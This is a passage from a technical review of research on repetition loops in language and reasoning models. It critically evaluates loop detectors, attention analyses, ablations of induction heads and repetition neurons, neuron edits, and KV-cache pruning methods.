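The researchers tested the detector on eight reasoning models with greedy decoding, using at least 50 looping and 50 normal traces for each. An alarm counted as a success if it came before the verbatim repetition began. The detector caught 64% to 76% of loops and raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal traces. On average, successful alarms came 37 to 51 sentences (about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens) before the repetition began. When a single sentence above the threshold was enough to trigger an alarm, the detector caught 72% to 86% of loops, but false alarms rose to between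 40% and 62%.

The false-alarm rate, which Duan and colleagues describe as low, would be a serious problem in ordinary use. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the detector flagged 76% of looping traces and 28% of normal ones. If these rates also held at a temperature of 0.6, about 38% of alarms would be false on LoopBench (Duan), where 37% of the model's outputs ended in statement loops. On the graduate-level questions, where only about 6% of outputs did, some 85% of alarms would be false. The long warning time is also less impressive because a detector that flags 28% of normal traces will sometimes flag a looping trace early by chance.

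Even so, the gap between 76% and 28% is evidence that something differs before verbatim repetition starts. Unlike an attention share, the average vector of one sentence doesn't grow because the context contains more copies. The vector could still reflect the sentence's hesitant style, so the gap doesn't show that attention has changed.

The researchers also tried to end loops by inserting a short instruction to conclude and give the answer. When they inserted it after three repetitions of a statement, models finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 58% to 82% of cases. Inserting it at the detector's alarm raised this to between 66% and 88%. These percentages include cases where the model finished with a wrong answer. One new sentence was often enough to end a loop, even with all the repeated text still in the context, although Duan and colleagues describe these loops as nearly inescapable.

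### Comparing attention to the prompt and the output

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, built a detector from attention itself. They divided reasoning traces into four types:

- In direct answering, the model goes straight to an answer without reconsidering anything.
- In effective reflection, it reconsiders up to five times, makes progress and then answers.
- In excessive reflection, it reconsiders more than five times and adds little that is new.
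- In persistent looping, it repeats much the same words until it reaches the length limit.

The study covered five open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The normal traces came from standard maths and knowledge questions. The other traces came from inputs designed to provoke endless reflection or loops, because natural loops were too rare to collect in large numbers.

Their first measure is the prompt's attention share, averaged over layers. The second compares which words the model attends to in the prompt and in its own output. For each token type *v* that occurs in both, they computed the share of the prompt's attention that goes to *v*, written *q* with the subscript *P*, and the same for the generated text, with the subscript *G*. The similarity in one layer is

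$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v} \left| q_P(v) - q_G(v) \right|$$

and they averaged it over layers. It equals 1 if attention falls on the same words in the same proportions in both regions.

In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the mean similarity was 0.81 for direct answers and 0.71 for effective reflection, but 0.39 for loops and 0.12 for excessive reflection. Excessive reflection also scored below normal reasoning in the other four models. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that uncontrolled reasoning distributes attention abnormally.

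Repetition can lower this score without any change in attention. Suppose a prompt contains 100 different tokens once each, and the model's output so far uses the same 100 equally often. If attention is perfectly even, the similarity is 1. The model then loops over five of these tokens until they make up 90% of its output, with the other 10% as varied as before. Attention is still even, but each loop token gets 18.1% of the attention to the output and 1% of the attention to the prompt. The similarity falls to 0.145.

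Excessive reflection scored lower than looping even though its wording varies more, so repetition alone doesn't explain the lower score. The two types of trace came from different inputs, so some of the difference may come from the prompts. In one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, loops barely differed from normal reasoning, with a similarity of 0.75 compared with 0.81 for effective reflection.

### When correcting for length creates a trend

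Zhang and colleagues' other measure partly controls for length by dividing the attention share by the share that evenly spread attention would give. This ratio is the lift described earlier. According to their main analysis, attention in looping traces first resembles attention in direct answers and then shifts towards recently generated text.

It isn't clear that the curves support this. The text defines the measure as attention to the prompt, but the formula adds up the weights on the generated tokens, and the interpretations switch between the two. In GLM-4.7-Flash's looping traces, the corrected value rose from 0.93 to 44.25 over 4,000 generated tokens. Attention to the output cannot produce such a value. With a 400-token prompt, for example, the output would make up 91% of the context, so its lift could not exceed 1.1. The value for this model must therefore measure attention to the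 prompt, which must be short and still receive a great deal of attention.

Zhang and colleagues accordingly describe this model's loops as strongly anchored to the prompt, the opposite of their general account. But a sink could also produce the rise. With a prompt of 50 tokens and 4,000 generated tokens, attention spread evenly would give the prompt 1.2%. If a sink at the start of the prompt took a constant 55%, the prompt's lift would be about 45. The lift has to be close to 1 at the beginning, when almost the whole context is prompt, so it would rise more than fortyfold although the sink's weight never changed.

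The curves from Zhang and colleagues differ between types of reasoning. These differences are useful for classification but are weak evidence about where attention goes in a looping model. Removing the attention sinks would help, but the researchers don't report doing so.

### How early the attention signal appears

The classifier uses three numbers: the trend in the prompt's attention share, the similarity score and the logarithm of the output's length so far. It assigned the right type to 89.8% of traces on average. Zhang and colleagues argue that this accuracy doesn't come mainly from length, since normal traces averaged between 1,184 and 2,120 tokens, depending on the model, and the classifier often identified bad traces before they reached that length.

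The table shows when its combined probability for excessive reflection and looping first passed each of three levels. Each row covers a different set of provoking inputs, and each figure is the average token position across traces that went wrong.

| Input set | Recorded start of repetition | Probability reaches 0.5 | Probability reaches 0.7 | Probability reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 994 | 75 | 267 | 1,911 |
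| Second | 2,141 | 997 | 1,269 | 2,461 |
| Third | 4,447 | 450 | 735 | 1,599 |

The signal reached 0.7 before repetition began in all three sets, so repeated copies cannot have caused it. But on the first set it passed 0.5 after only 75 tokens, when the model had hardly started reasoning. The classifier may have been responding to the kind of input rather than to a developing problem in the model's reasoning.

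Traces from these inputs that didn't loop support this suspicion. On the first set, the classifier classed 18% of such traces as normal in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and none in two other models, and most often labelled them excessive reflection. In GLM-4.7-Flash, no input from this set led to a loop, yet the classifier labelled every trace excessive reflection. Zhang and colleagues reply that the model may be reflecting excessively without looping, and they show one such trace, in which it worked out the right answer and then kept questioning it. That may be true of many of these traces, but an early alarm on this set still doesn't predict a loop.

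The second set is a better test because two models produced both looping and non-looping traces on it. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the classifier correctly classified 80% of the looping traces and 85% of the others, so it could not have relied on the type of input alone. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it correctly classified every looping trace but only a third of the others. These results are promising, but they don't show how well the classifier separated the two groups before repetition began.

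### Changing the attention back

If abnormal attention helps to sustain loops, making it more normal should reduce them. Zhang and colleagues ran the classifier on each trace at intervals and intervened once the predicted probability of excessive reflection or looping rose above 0.5. In selected layers, they moved the prompt's share of attention towards its level in normal traces of the same length. They also reduced attention to words that received more attention in the output than in the prompt, and spread the attention they removed over the rest of the output.

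Across the five models, the average loop rate on the loop-provoking inputs fell from 37.0% to 27.2%. It fell in every model, from 56.0% to 40.0% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B but only from 28.8% to 26.4% in Qwen3.6-27B. Most of the reduction came from the second set of inputs, where the rate fell from 34% to 13%. On the third set, which caused the most loops, it fell only from 61% to 53%. Accuracy on normal questions rose by an average of 4 percentage points.

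This is better evidence for a causal role of attention than any of the recordings, since the researchers changed the weights and the loops became rarer. But it doesn't show that the particular changes mattered. The researchers ran the provoking inputs at temperature 0, so no randomness could take the model out of a loop, and almost any disturbance might have helped. Lee and colleagues, after all, prevented more than half of greedy loops by changing two tokens. A sham intervention, such as moving the same amount of attention between random tokens, would have helped settle this.

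Changing attention is one way to disrupt a loop, but the comparison with other methods gives no reason to think it is a special one. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a method that adjusts internal activations without targeting attention lowered the loop rate from 56.0% to 37.3%, slightly more than the attention changes did, and left accuracy on normal questions at 66.4%. Blocking every repeated sequence of three tokens removed all loops but lowered accuracy to 58.4%.

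### When the copying heads join in

Tracking the output of individual heads avoids distortion from a growing region. Mahaut and Franzon (2025) did this in *Repetitions are not all alike*, using Pythia, a family of open models made for research. They gave the model the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. It began to repeat itself in 82% of cases. For each loop, they then made a second prompt containing only the repeated passage, written twice. Both prompts led to the same loop, but at the start, only the second contained copies to imitate.

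For each head, they trained a mapping from its output to scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. They checked whether the head favoured the token that would continue the loop or the most likely token that would break it. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version, two heads supported repetition in both conditions. With the natural prompts, these heads' contribution was small at first, then rose abruptly to its peak in the second cycle, once the context contained two identical passages.

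The delay is hard to explain as an effect of length, and it fits the idea that copying heads sustain a loop they didn't start. With the natural prompts, the probability of the loop's tokens was high from the first cycle, before these heads peaked. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that many heads each contributed a little. The evidence is correlational because they didn't switch off any heads. Pythia is also much weaker than current reasoning models.

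In the same comparison, some heads supported the loop in only one condition, and one supported it after natural prompts but opposed it after the prepared copies. The model had originally written the repeated passage in both conditions, but the passage followed the opening of a human sentence in the natural prompts and had nothing before it in the prepared copies. The comparison therefore shows that earlier context affects which heads take part, but it doesn't establish whether models treat their own repetitions differently from copies in a prompt.

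### A model that reads its input separately

Ordinary language models read the prompt and their own output through the same attention heads, which makes it hard to separate the influence of the two. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, uses one set of heads in its text-writing half to attend to the audio and another to attend to the words it has already written. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) used this separation to study recordings that make Whisper repeat itself.

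Glazer and colleagues plot a repetitive sequence in which the output of the audio attention in layer 18 was strong at first, then declined as the repetition began. The output of the attention to earlier words rose and stayed high. The researchers suggest that the loss of attention to the audio triggers the loop, and that attention to the model's own words is a later symptom.

They tested this on 102 recordings in English and Japanese by replacing the output of one component at a time with its output for a clean recording. Replacing the audio attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and replacing it in layer 18 stopped it in another 13%. Replacing the attention to the model's own words had no measurable effect in any layer.

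This counts against the simplest version of the feedback hypothesis, in which attention to earlier copies is all that keeps a loop going, but it doesn't rule out that this attention contributes. Whisper has 32 layers that attend to its own words, so when the researchers altered one, the others could still copy. Replacing the audio attention also gave the model information from a clean recording, which may have given it something else to write. And a transcription model always has a next word to find in the audio, while a language model that has no obvious continuation may have nothing comparable in its prompt.

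## Experiments that alter attention heads, neurons and features

Switching off 31 induction heads, out of 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, sharply reduces the model's repetition loops but also makes it much worse at recognising a pattern from examples in its prompt (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*). Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote what followed it. A model needs to copy to learn from examples, so deleting these heads would be a poor remedy.

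### Switching off induction heads

Doan and colleagues chose the heads without using any loops. They repeated sequences of 50 random tokens four times, ranked every head by how much attention it gave to the matching tokens in earlier copies, and kept the top 3%, which gave the 31 heads. They then took 100 texts in which the model had looped under greedy decoding and generated them again with these heads switched off from the point where the repetition began.

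Switching off randomly chosen heads also reduced loops somewhat. When the researchers switched off more than the top 3% of induction heads, loops became more common again. They conclude that only a small set of heads is responsible. Another possibility is that switching off many heads damages the model so badly that it loops for other reasons, since switching off more heads in their classification tests led to broken output.

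In one of those tests, the model saw ten labelled sequences of letters and had to label a new one. Sequences with a pattern, such as "X H X H", were labelled "Foo", and random ones were labelled "Bar". Without the 31 heads, the share of patterned items that the model labelled correctly fell by 53 to 77 percentage points across five such tasks.

Removing random heads and random neurons together hardly changed the pattern recognition scores, but removing random heads alone prevented some loops. Loops therefore seem easier to disturb than pattern recognition, at least under greedy decoding.

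### Do induction heads take over the output?

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, propose that loops occur when induction heads drown out the other heads. They call this toxicity and measure it, up to a constant factor, with the ratio

$$\tau_t \propto \frac{\lVert \mathbf{l}_{\text{ind}} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{l}_{\text{ind}} \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{l}_{\text{other}} \rVert}$$

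Here **l** with the subscript "ind" is what the induction heads add to the logits at step *t*, **l** with the subscript "other" is what all other heads add, and the double bars denote a vector's length.

They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by asking it for 512 repetitions. The ratio rose sharply as the model repeated, but stayed fairly low on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The entropy of the next-token distribution also fell faster when the ratio was at least 0.65 (a rate of 1.7) than when it was below 0.5 (a rate of 0.3).

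This is to be expected, since the prompt instructed the model to copy, and copying heads should contribute more when it does so. The ratio also has weaknesses as a measure of influence. It leaves out the feed-forward layers, doesn't record which token the heads promote, and, like the repetition penalty that Hollows criticised, depends on the arbitrary zero point of the logits.

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that toxicity makes entropy collapse, but it assumes that entropy starts at its maximum, with every token equally likely. That maximum is about 11.9 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, whereas the entropy they measured starts near 5.

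Their remedy, called descaling, divides the output of each induction head by ln(*t* + *c*), with *c* set to 2. The heads keep about 22% of their normal output at the 100th token and 16% at the 512th. If the constant factor is 1, the new ratio is

$$\tilde{\tau}_t = \frac{\tau_t}{(1-\tau_t)\ln(t+c) + \tau_t}$$

so a ratio of 0.65 at the 512th token falls to 0.23. The fall follows from the arithmetic and would occur whether or not the heads cause loops.

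The evidence that descaling controls repetition is inconsistent. According to the text, the model with weakened heads accurately followed requests for up to 512 repetitions, but the results table gives 118.9 for a target of 512. The researchers also tried dividing by *t*, which weakens the heads far more, leaving them 1% of their output at the 100th token. The table gives 186.7 for this version. If these numbers count repetitions, weakening the heads further increased repetition, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

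The reported effect of *c* is also puzzling. Wang and colleagues found 1 too weak and 10 too strong, yet by the 100th token the divisors these values produce differ by less than 2%.

Descaling raised perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, only slightly, from 2.21 to 2.25. But descaling depends on position rather than on repetition, so it also weakens copying late in a long answer that isn't looping, where a model may need to copy a name or a list of facts.

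Shuxun Wang, the first author, withdrew the paper in December 2025 with the comment "Need to be refined". A 2026 survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, still presents toxicity as an explanation of loops. Doan and colleagues' ablation is currently much better evidence that induction heads contribute to loops.

### Why one kind of head is not enough

Even good evidence about induction heads may apply to only some loops. Mahaut and Franzon compared natural loops, which arose after human text, with the same loops prompted by two ready-made copies. Two heads supported repetition in both conditions, but the rest of the model behaved differently.

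After ready-made copies, the model was at first much less sure of the next token than in a natural loop, but it quickly became confident. Most heads contributed almost nothing, but a few strongly promoted the loop, and others increasingly counteracted it as the copies accumulated. After human text, almost every head promoted the loop a little, and none counteracted it significantly.

Top-*p* sampling also affected the two kinds of loop differently. Across the whole dataset, loops after human text often continued under sampling but with different wording, while those after several ready-made copies stayed close to the greedy version. In one example, the greedy output in both conditions repeated a line advertising a download of a *Mortal Kombat* film. After ready-made copies, the model kept repeating this line even when it could sample from its entire vocabulary. After human text, it repeated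 a line about a different film with *p* at 0.2 and stopped looping with *p* at 0.6 or 1.

Mahaut and Franzon conclude that at least two partly independent mechanisms produce repetition. One copies from local context, and the other draws on broader context through many heads at once. The second may trigger the first once the text contains enough repetitions to copy.

This limits what induction heads can explain about loops. Doan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found the heads they studied with artificial copying tests, which resemble the ready-made copies. Such tests would miss heads that matter mainly when a loop arises naturally. One Pythia head favoured natural loops but opposed those from ready-made copies, so removing it might reduce the first kind and increase the second. If many heads each contribute a little at the start of a loop, that would also help explain why removing random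 heads prevented some of Doan and colleagues' loops.

These measurements don't establish separate mechanisms, though, because the ready-made copies had no text before them, and the same mechanism may have had less context to use. Ablating a head that was active almost only after ready-made copies could decide between these explanations. If there are two mechanisms, the ablation should weaken loops that follow ready-made copies and leave natural loops nearly unchanged. The difference may also depend on model size, because the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, relied on the same two heads in both conditions.

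### Neurons that respond to repetition

In each layer, a feed-forward network follows the attention heads. It computes thousands of values, called neurons, from the vector at each position. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's value, to the model's working vector at that position.

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a model repeats itself. They used three English models and one Japanese model, with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters, and collected 1,000 looping texts from each. For every neuron *n*, they compared its average activity in the 30 tokens after the onset with its average in the 30 tokens before:

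$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{a}_n^{\,\text{before}}$$

They defined the onset of repetition as the point where the repeated passage begins for the second time. The neurons with the highest scores, which they call repetition neurons, were most common in the last layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle layers. The top neurons became steadily more active as the repetition continued.

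A neuron with a high score could be responding to repetition rather than causing it, so Hiraoka and Inui tested both directions. They took 100 new looping texts from each model and set the neurons' activity to zero from the point where the repetition began. This reduced the number of loops by up to 25%, or up to 35% with the best settings, more than zeroing random neurons did. Perplexity did not rise much.

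The researchers also took 100 texts without repetition and increased the neurons' activity from the 51st token onwards. This caused loops more often than the same change to random neurons did. In one text about stainless steel sinks, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then began copying sentences from before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to promote copying of earlier text, rather than making the model repeat whatever token comes next. But many texts also started looping when the researchers activated random neurons, so an unusual internal state can be enough to cause repetition.

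Hiraoka and Inui estimate from the first test that these neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem, but this takes the result too literally. The true contribution could be larger if other neurons take over when the researchers remove some, or smaller if almost any disturbance at the onset can prevent a greedy loop.

Doan and colleagues divided the repetition neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by depth, removed 250 at a time, and found that the effect depended on which layers the neurons were in. Removing those in the last fifth of the layers cut loops by up to 40%, but the share of correctly labelled patterns also fell by 38 to 68 percentage points. Removing those in the middle fifth also reduced loops, and the share of correctly labelled patterns fell by only 2 to 7 points.

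Results were similar for translation. Across three language pairs, removing the middle neurons changed the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a 100-point scale, by between −0.8 and +0.2 points. Removing the late neurons lowered it by 3.6 to 12.0 points. The middle neurons are therefore the better target for reducing loops without losing the ability to copy.

### Features spread over many neurons

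A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to interpret. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, therefore searched for features, directions in the model's internal vectors that ideally each represent one thing. They found these with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a vector **x** from a small number of directions:

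$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{w}_i$$

Each **w** is a feature's direction, and *f* is its strength, which is zero for most features at any moment. The researchers strengthen feature *i* by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's vector.

Researchers studied GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To choose which layers to examine, they used prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer favoured "Jack" over "Jackson" as the next token. The middle layers and the final layer contributed most. In the two most important layers, they raised features to between 1.5 and 2 times their original activity and kept those that made the generated text repetitive enough to pass a threshold.

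Strengthening these repetition features increased repetition, while strengthening other features by the same amount did not. But the researchers had used the same test to sort the features into these two groups, so the comparison is a real control only if the difference holds on new prompts.

Weakening the features is a fairer test, because they weren't selected for the effect of weakening them. Yao and colleagues report that weakening them reduced repetition without harming the models' performance. It is unclear whether the features arise in attention or feed-forward layers, because the vectors used to choose the layers combine the outputs of both. The "Jack" prompts may also have biased the search towards layers that handle runs of a single token, and such runs can behave like attention sinks.

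### When changing one neuron stops a loop

Lazaridis and colleagues permanently changed the weights of four Gemma 4 models. They tested the models on eight requests for lists, such as constellations or television episodes. They ran each request with eight random seeds, both with and without a reasoning phase, which gave 128 outputs per model.

To find candidates, they recorded one looping output per model and disabled the attention or feed-forward part of each layer in turn, measuring how the probability of the loop's next token changed. In the three models with ordinary feed-forward layers, they then scored every neuron in a promising layer with

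$$\Delta_n = -\sum_p a_n(p)\, \frac{\partial \log p(t)}{\partial a_n(p)}$$

where *a* is the neuron's activity at position *p* and *t* is the loop token. The score estimates how much the token's log-probability would change without the neuron. A negative score marks a neuron that supports the loop. Because this is only an estimate for one output, the researchers chose the final edits by generating complete answers.

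The smallest model, E2B, looped in 13 of its 128 outputs. Setting the three neurons in layer 10 that most supported looping to zero reduced this to four. The remaining loops settled on different constellations in different runs, so other neurons could apparently sustain the same failure. Reversing the sign of a single neuron, so that it worked against the direction it had supported, eliminated all 13 loops. The largest drop on a general benchmark was about 2.6 percentage points.

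But Lazaridis and colleagues had chosen this neuron using the same prompts and seeds. On 96 outputs from new seeds and six new prompts, the edit only reduced the number of loops from six to four, stopping five of the original loops and causing three new ones. The number of outputs that ended on their own also fell, from 90 to 81. Editing one neuron can therefore change whether a particular output loops without reliably controlling repetition in general.

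The team's preferred edits did better on the new outputs. The table compares them with random edits of the same size and kind. Each number is out of 96, and the numbers for random edits are averages over five edits.

| Model | Selected edit | Loops before | Loops after | Loops after random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed, one amplified | 6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | Three neurons removed | 18 | 2 | 14.6 |
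| 26B | Three experts removed | 9 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons removed | 13 | 3 | 8.6 |

The strongest result is for E4B, where editing three of 430,080 neurons reduced looping more than any of the random edits did, with no measurable loss on general benchmarks. In E2B, the edit also made the model's lists less complete. On prompts with a known set of answers, their average coverage fell from 80% to 70%. All the remaining evidence of loop reduction comes from reworded versions of four original prompts, because neither the original nor the edited models looped on the two new subjects.

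A clear internal signal can be misleading, as it was in the 26B model. Each of the model's layers contains 128 alternative feed-forward networks, known as experts, and selects a few for each token. In one recorded loop, the model used three of these experts for over 60% of tokens, compared with under 6% before the loop. Five of the eight original outputs for that prompt looped, and removing these three experts stopped all five loops. On the new prompts and seeds, however, removing them worked no better than removing random experts.

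Even within one model, the highest-scoring neurons varied from loop to loop. Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the scoring on six looping outputs from each of two models. For outputs from the same prompt, the lists of the top 100 neurons had an average overlap of only 0.10 in E4B and 0.21 in 31B. The scores are therefore useful for finding neurons to test, but they don't identify a fixed loop circuit.

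In the 31B model, removing the combined neurons from two lists, one for each television series, stopped all 13 loops that had occurred with reasoning switched on. Removing only the neurons that ranked highly for both series left at least nine loops. These shared sets contained only 10 to 33 neurons, so their small size could explain much of the difference.

An edit can also do less harm than a repetition penalty. With a penalty of 1.3, E4B failed to write acceptable code in 22 of 30 attempts at a long program. It invented the command "writable!" after the penalty had made the correct "writeln!" less likely. The edited model passed all 30 attempts with no penalty. This comparison covers only one programming task and a strong penalty. With the penalty at 1.15, the original model also passed all 30 attempts.

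### Loops that continue in new words

When allowed 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the larger models often fell into semantic loops on difficult lists, correcting themselves over and over. The table shows the results for 48 outputs from each version, with reasoning switched on and no repetition penalty.

| Model | Verbatim loop or repeated list entry | Still correcting itself at the limit | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
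| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The edits made exact repetition less common, but fewer outputs finished. In most of the outputs that no longer repeated verbatim, the 31B model corrected itself endlessly instead. Counting only verbatim loops would therefore make the edits look like an improvement, even though the model became less likely to complete its task.

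This fits the idea that copying sustains many loops but doesn't start them. If a model can't recall an episode title, weakening the neurons that make it repeat a wrong title won't give it the right one. Lazaridis and colleagues consider missing knowledge a plausible cause but haven't shown that it is one. One could test this directly by putting the correct list in the prompt and checking whether the self-correction and the verbatim loops disappear.

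The edits may also have damaged useful checks. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the original 31B model completed the list of 88 constellations in five of eight runs. Before answering, it went through the final letters of the alphabet and noted that no names were missing. The edited model did this in only one run and went on to correct itself in the others.

When the researchers instead removed experts in 26B that were active during long self-correction, this caused loops in five of eight attempts to list the original Pokémon. Some of the parts involved in endless checking are probably also needed for ordinary checking.

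### How heads and neurons work together

A feed-forward network processes each position separately, so its neurons can respond to repetition only if attention has already brought information about the earlier copies to the current position. When Hiraoka and Inui activated neurons and the model copied its sentences about sinks, the neurons may have made copying more likely, but attention heads must have supplied the wording.

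Doan and colleagues propose a more specific sequence, in which induction heads detect the repetition and then activate repetition neurons. Their main evidence is that removing both did more damage than removing either alone. The share of correctly labelled patterns fell by more than 90% in three of five tasks. Such a sequence could explain this result, but so could heads and neurons influencing the output separately. A cleaner test is to switch off the heads and see whether the neurons become less active. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes repetition neurons as often being downstream of induction heads, which is a stronger claim than the ablations justify.

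Heads other than induction heads could supply the signal to repetition neurons. Induction heads attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current token, and Hiraoka and Inui also looked for heads that attend to the earlier copy itself. In Gemma-2B, repetition neurons were concentrated in some of the same layers as both kinds of head. In the Pythia and Llama models, their layers matched those of induction heads only weakly, but some groups of repetition neurons in early layers were in the same layers as the other kind of head. Sharing a layer is weak evidence of a connection, since a neuron can also use information from any earlier layer.

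Not all feed-forward layers support repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues disabled one part at a time in a loop from the 26B model. Removing the attention in layer 16 lowered the probability of the next loop token by 0.24, while removing the feed-forward part of layer 26 raised it by 0.14, which means that part had been suppressing the loop. The feed-forward parts of layers 28 and 29 supported the loop. It is therefore too simple to say that attention causes repetition and feed-forward layers amplify it.

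The studies differ on what neurons at different depths do. Hiraoka and Inui suggested that neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and those in the last layers copy. Doan and colleagues found that pattern recognition depended much more on the last layers, which doesn't fit that division well. The studies are more consistent about where to intervene. Doan and colleagues got their best trade-off from the middle fifth of the layers, and the most successful Gemma edits were 43% and 60% of the way through the model.

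These experiments also don't show whether the same changes could end a loop after 50 copies. Hiraoka and Inui, like Doan and colleagues, switched parts off at the onset, when the context contained only one full copy. Lazaridis and colleagues' edits were active from the first token. Changes that prevent a loop might be too weak to end it later, because the probability of the loop's tokens is usually far higher after 50 copies.

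The ablation of induction heads is also the most relevant result on whether it matters who wrote the repeated text. Doan and colleagues found these heads using random tokens they had supplied, and removing the heads reduced loops in text the model had written. The heads that respond to repetition in supplied text therefore appear to help sustain loops in the model's own text, so there is no need to assume a separate mechanism for the model's own words.

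## Experiments that edit or remove the earlier text

If copies in the context keep a loop going, deleting them should end it, even after the loop has run for hundreds of tokens. *LoopGuard* tests this with a program that removes the repeated text from the KV cache when it detects a loop in the output. On prompts that nearly always caused loops, the share of looping outputs fell by more than 90 percentage points.

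### Which tokens stay in the cache

The cache grows with every token, so some programs cap its size and permanently discard the entries they expect to need least. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention. *Random Attention* (2026) gives H2O's score for token *i* at step *t* as

$$s_i = \sum_{t'=i}^{t} \alpha_i^{(t')}$$

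where α is the attention weight that token *i* received at each step since it entered the cache.

*LoopGuard* argues that H2O makes loops worse. Once some heads fix on a short repeated tail, the repeated tokens collect high scores, so H2O keeps them and discards the varied text that might have led the model out of the loop. This is plausible, but H2O's score is a running total, which also favours old tokens. A repeated token that gets 2% of the attention for 100 steps ends up with the same score as an old one that got 0.1% for 2,000 steps.

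The paper also claims that reusing the cache stabilises loops even when nothing is discarded. That can't be right, because a complete cache only saves recalculating keys and values that would come out the same. Apart from rounding differences, the model would loop in the same way without it.

### Prompts designed to cause loops

For these tests, Dongjie Xu and colleagues built LoopBench (Xu). One of its two tasks has 300 prompts, averaging 3,853 tokens, that ask for a JSON list of the people, organisations and places in a long, repetitive news text. In a sample about a Chinese balloon over the United States, a model with a full cache listed the Pentagon and the State Department, then federal departments with little connection to the story, such as Education and Agriculture. Finally, it repeated "U.S. Air Force Academy" without end. As in the constellations example, the model seems to have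 run out of good answers before it began to loop.

The other task has 200 prompts, averaging 5,376 tokens. Each contains a story and instructions for the model to interpret it, correct itself, expand on the result and start again. The prompt includes one or two finished rounds and ends at the header of the next. A model that generates text up to the length limit on this task is therefore partly following its instructions.

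An output counts as a loop if it meets three conditions:

- At most 20% of its tokens are different from one another.
- A compression program can shrink it to 12% of its size or less.
- It runs to at least 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed.

In JSON, the diversity condition does little to distinguish a loop from a long, correct list. If each of 100 correct records has 25 tokens and adds three new ones, only about 13% of the tokens are distinct. Telling the two apart therefore depends mostly on the compression test.

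### Cutting out the repeated tail

The guard checks the latest 256 tokens for three warning signs: low diversity, high compressibility, and at least six consecutive steps with the top token's probability above 0.9. It reacts only if at least two are present. To avoid reacting to a brief repetition, it also requires that almost nothing new has appeared for several steps, or that the end of the text keeps matching what came just before it.

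The guard then cuts the cache to at most 1,024 tokens. It keeps the first 32 tokens of the context, an evenly spaced sample of the older text, and a sample of the recent text without the repeated blocks. It then waits 32 tokens before acting again. If the loop soon returns, the guard keeps less of the recent text the next time.

The table shows the share of outputs that looped under greedy decoding. H2O and StreamingLLM had the same limit of 1,024 cached tokens.

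| Task and model | Full cache | StreamingLLM | H2O | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON list, Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| JSON list, Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Repeated interpretation, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 97.2% | 99.8% | 2.7% |
| Repeated interpretation, Llama-3.2-1B | 94.7% | 98.4% | 100% | 2.3% |

The researchers ran each of the 200 prompts three times and got identical outputs, so every rate in the lower two rows should be a multiple of 0.5%. Six of the eight are not. The decimals are therefore unreliable, though the effect is too large for this to change the conclusion.

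The loop criterion also makes the guard look more effective than it is. Outputs with the guard averaged between 1,326 and 1,457 tokens, and an output that loops for 500 tokens and then stops doesn't count as a loop. Still, the text became more varied. For Qwen3-1.7B on the JSON task, the averages imply about 700 different tokens per output with the guard and 215 without it. LoopBench (Xu) doesn't score whether the lists were correct.

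The guard may have worked because it removed copies, or because almost any disturbance can break a greedy loop. Results from a variant that pruned the cache all the time, without waiting for a loop, count against the second explanation. It intervened 12.5 times per output, compared with 4.8 for the full guard, yet 79.8% of outputs still looped. However, more than half of these interventions came early, probably before there was a loop to break. Another variant, which relied only on high confidence, left 35.4% of outputs looping.

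### What the pruning removed

Pruning a token from the cache removes it from the context and stops every head in every layer from attending to it. If a loop then ends, it depended on something in the deleted text. But this doesn't show that attention had collapsed or that any head was behaving abnormally, because the reinforcement curves predict the same result from the number of copies alone.

The guard also removes much more than copies. A prompt of 3,853 tokens can't fit into 1,024 cache entries, so the model loses at least 73% of it. In the sample prompt, the request for JSON comes after the 32 protected tokens, so the guard can delete it. Some outputs may have stopped looping because the model could no longer read its task properly. A better control would delete the same number of tokens at the same moment but keep the repeated ones.

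The guard may also leave some information about the copies, because the model computed the keys and values of the surviving tokens while it could still attend to the copies. Removing this information completely requires deleting the copies from the text and having the model process the rest again.

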